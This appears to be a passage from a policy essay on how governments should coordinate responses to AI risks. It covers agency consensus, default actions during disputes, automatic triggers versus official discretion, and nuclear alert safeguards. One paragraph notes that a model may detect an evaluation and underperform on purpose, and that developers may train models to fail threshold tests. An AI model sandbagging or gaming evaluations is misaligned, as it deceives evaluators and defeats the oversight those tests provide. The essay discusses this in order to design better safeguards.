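The number of agencies that must agree before acting should depend on the step. Any one agency should be able to take a minor, reversible step alone, such as delaying a model's release by a week or checking hospital backups. The government should require agencies to agree before a step that could frighten an opponent or do lasting harm, most clearly before raising the alert level of nuclear forces. Having several agencies also helps less if they all rely on the same developer's test, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

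Voting doesn't help when agencies agree on the facts but want different things. If tests show a jump in AI hacking ability, a cyber agency might want defenders to get the new model at once. A health ministry might want to hold it back because it can also provide detailed information about biological viruses. Military commanders might worry that publicizing the test results would lead an opponent to suspect a cyberattack when its systems have ordinary faults. Governments seldom specify who should choose between these concerns.

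The December meeting on the White House accord touched on a possible example. CNA reports that the companies and officials discussed recent AI discoveries about cryptography, the methods that protect secret communications, and repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A serious weakness in common cryptography could affect hospitals, companies and military networks at the same time. The assessment may well be right, but the public statement doesn't identify which official would have had to act, or how quickly, if the government had found such a threat.

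A plan can at least specify what happens while people disagree about the evidence. The default should be to delay publishing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If the dispute is over withholding a security update from defenders, the update should be released by default, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. Each default should have an expiry date so that the side it favours can't win by prolonging the argument.

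### Automatic triggers and human discretion

An automatic trigger takes effect without a further decision. Its main advantage is that nobody has to find the courage to act when a popular product or a political promise is at stake. It also saves time, which matters a great deal when AI is improving quickly. The responders who saw OpenAI's warning signs in June might have stopped the agents if a rule had required them to.

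Automatic triggers are also easy to game. A company that can release a model only if it scores below a certain level has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to train the model to do badly on that test alone. The model may also detect the test and underperform. Using several tests, keeping some secret and letting outsiders run them would make gaming harder. Even a test that nobody games can stop working, as AISI's did when the newest models solved nearly all of its long tasks. A trigger tied to that test would have either stayed on permanently or become useless.

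An official with discretion can notice that a test has broken or that a high score has an innocent explanation. But the official can also delay, and competition makes delay attractive because every company and country can point to a rival that hasn't stopped. Automatic rules are also vulnerable, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge illustrates, because a company that can rewrite its own rule still has discretion and can use it before the rule is triggered.

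One workable compromise is a trigger that forces a decision. When a signpost passes the agreed threshold, a named official would have, say, ten days to act or publish the reasons for not acting, and a temporary safeguard could apply in the meantime. The developer could argue for a higher threshold, but someone else would have to approve it. This would leave room for judgement while making the evidence much harder to ignore, though officials could still publish weak reasons if nobody had the power to challenge them.

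Nuclear command needs a different rule because a false alarm there could be fatal. Automatic retaliation, which attracted some teams in Schneider and colleagues' war game, is the worst choice. Any automatic response should give people more time to decide. For instance, if an AI system produced a suspicious signal, the rule could require officers to check a separate sensor and contact the other government through the incident channel. People would still decide whether to raise the alert.
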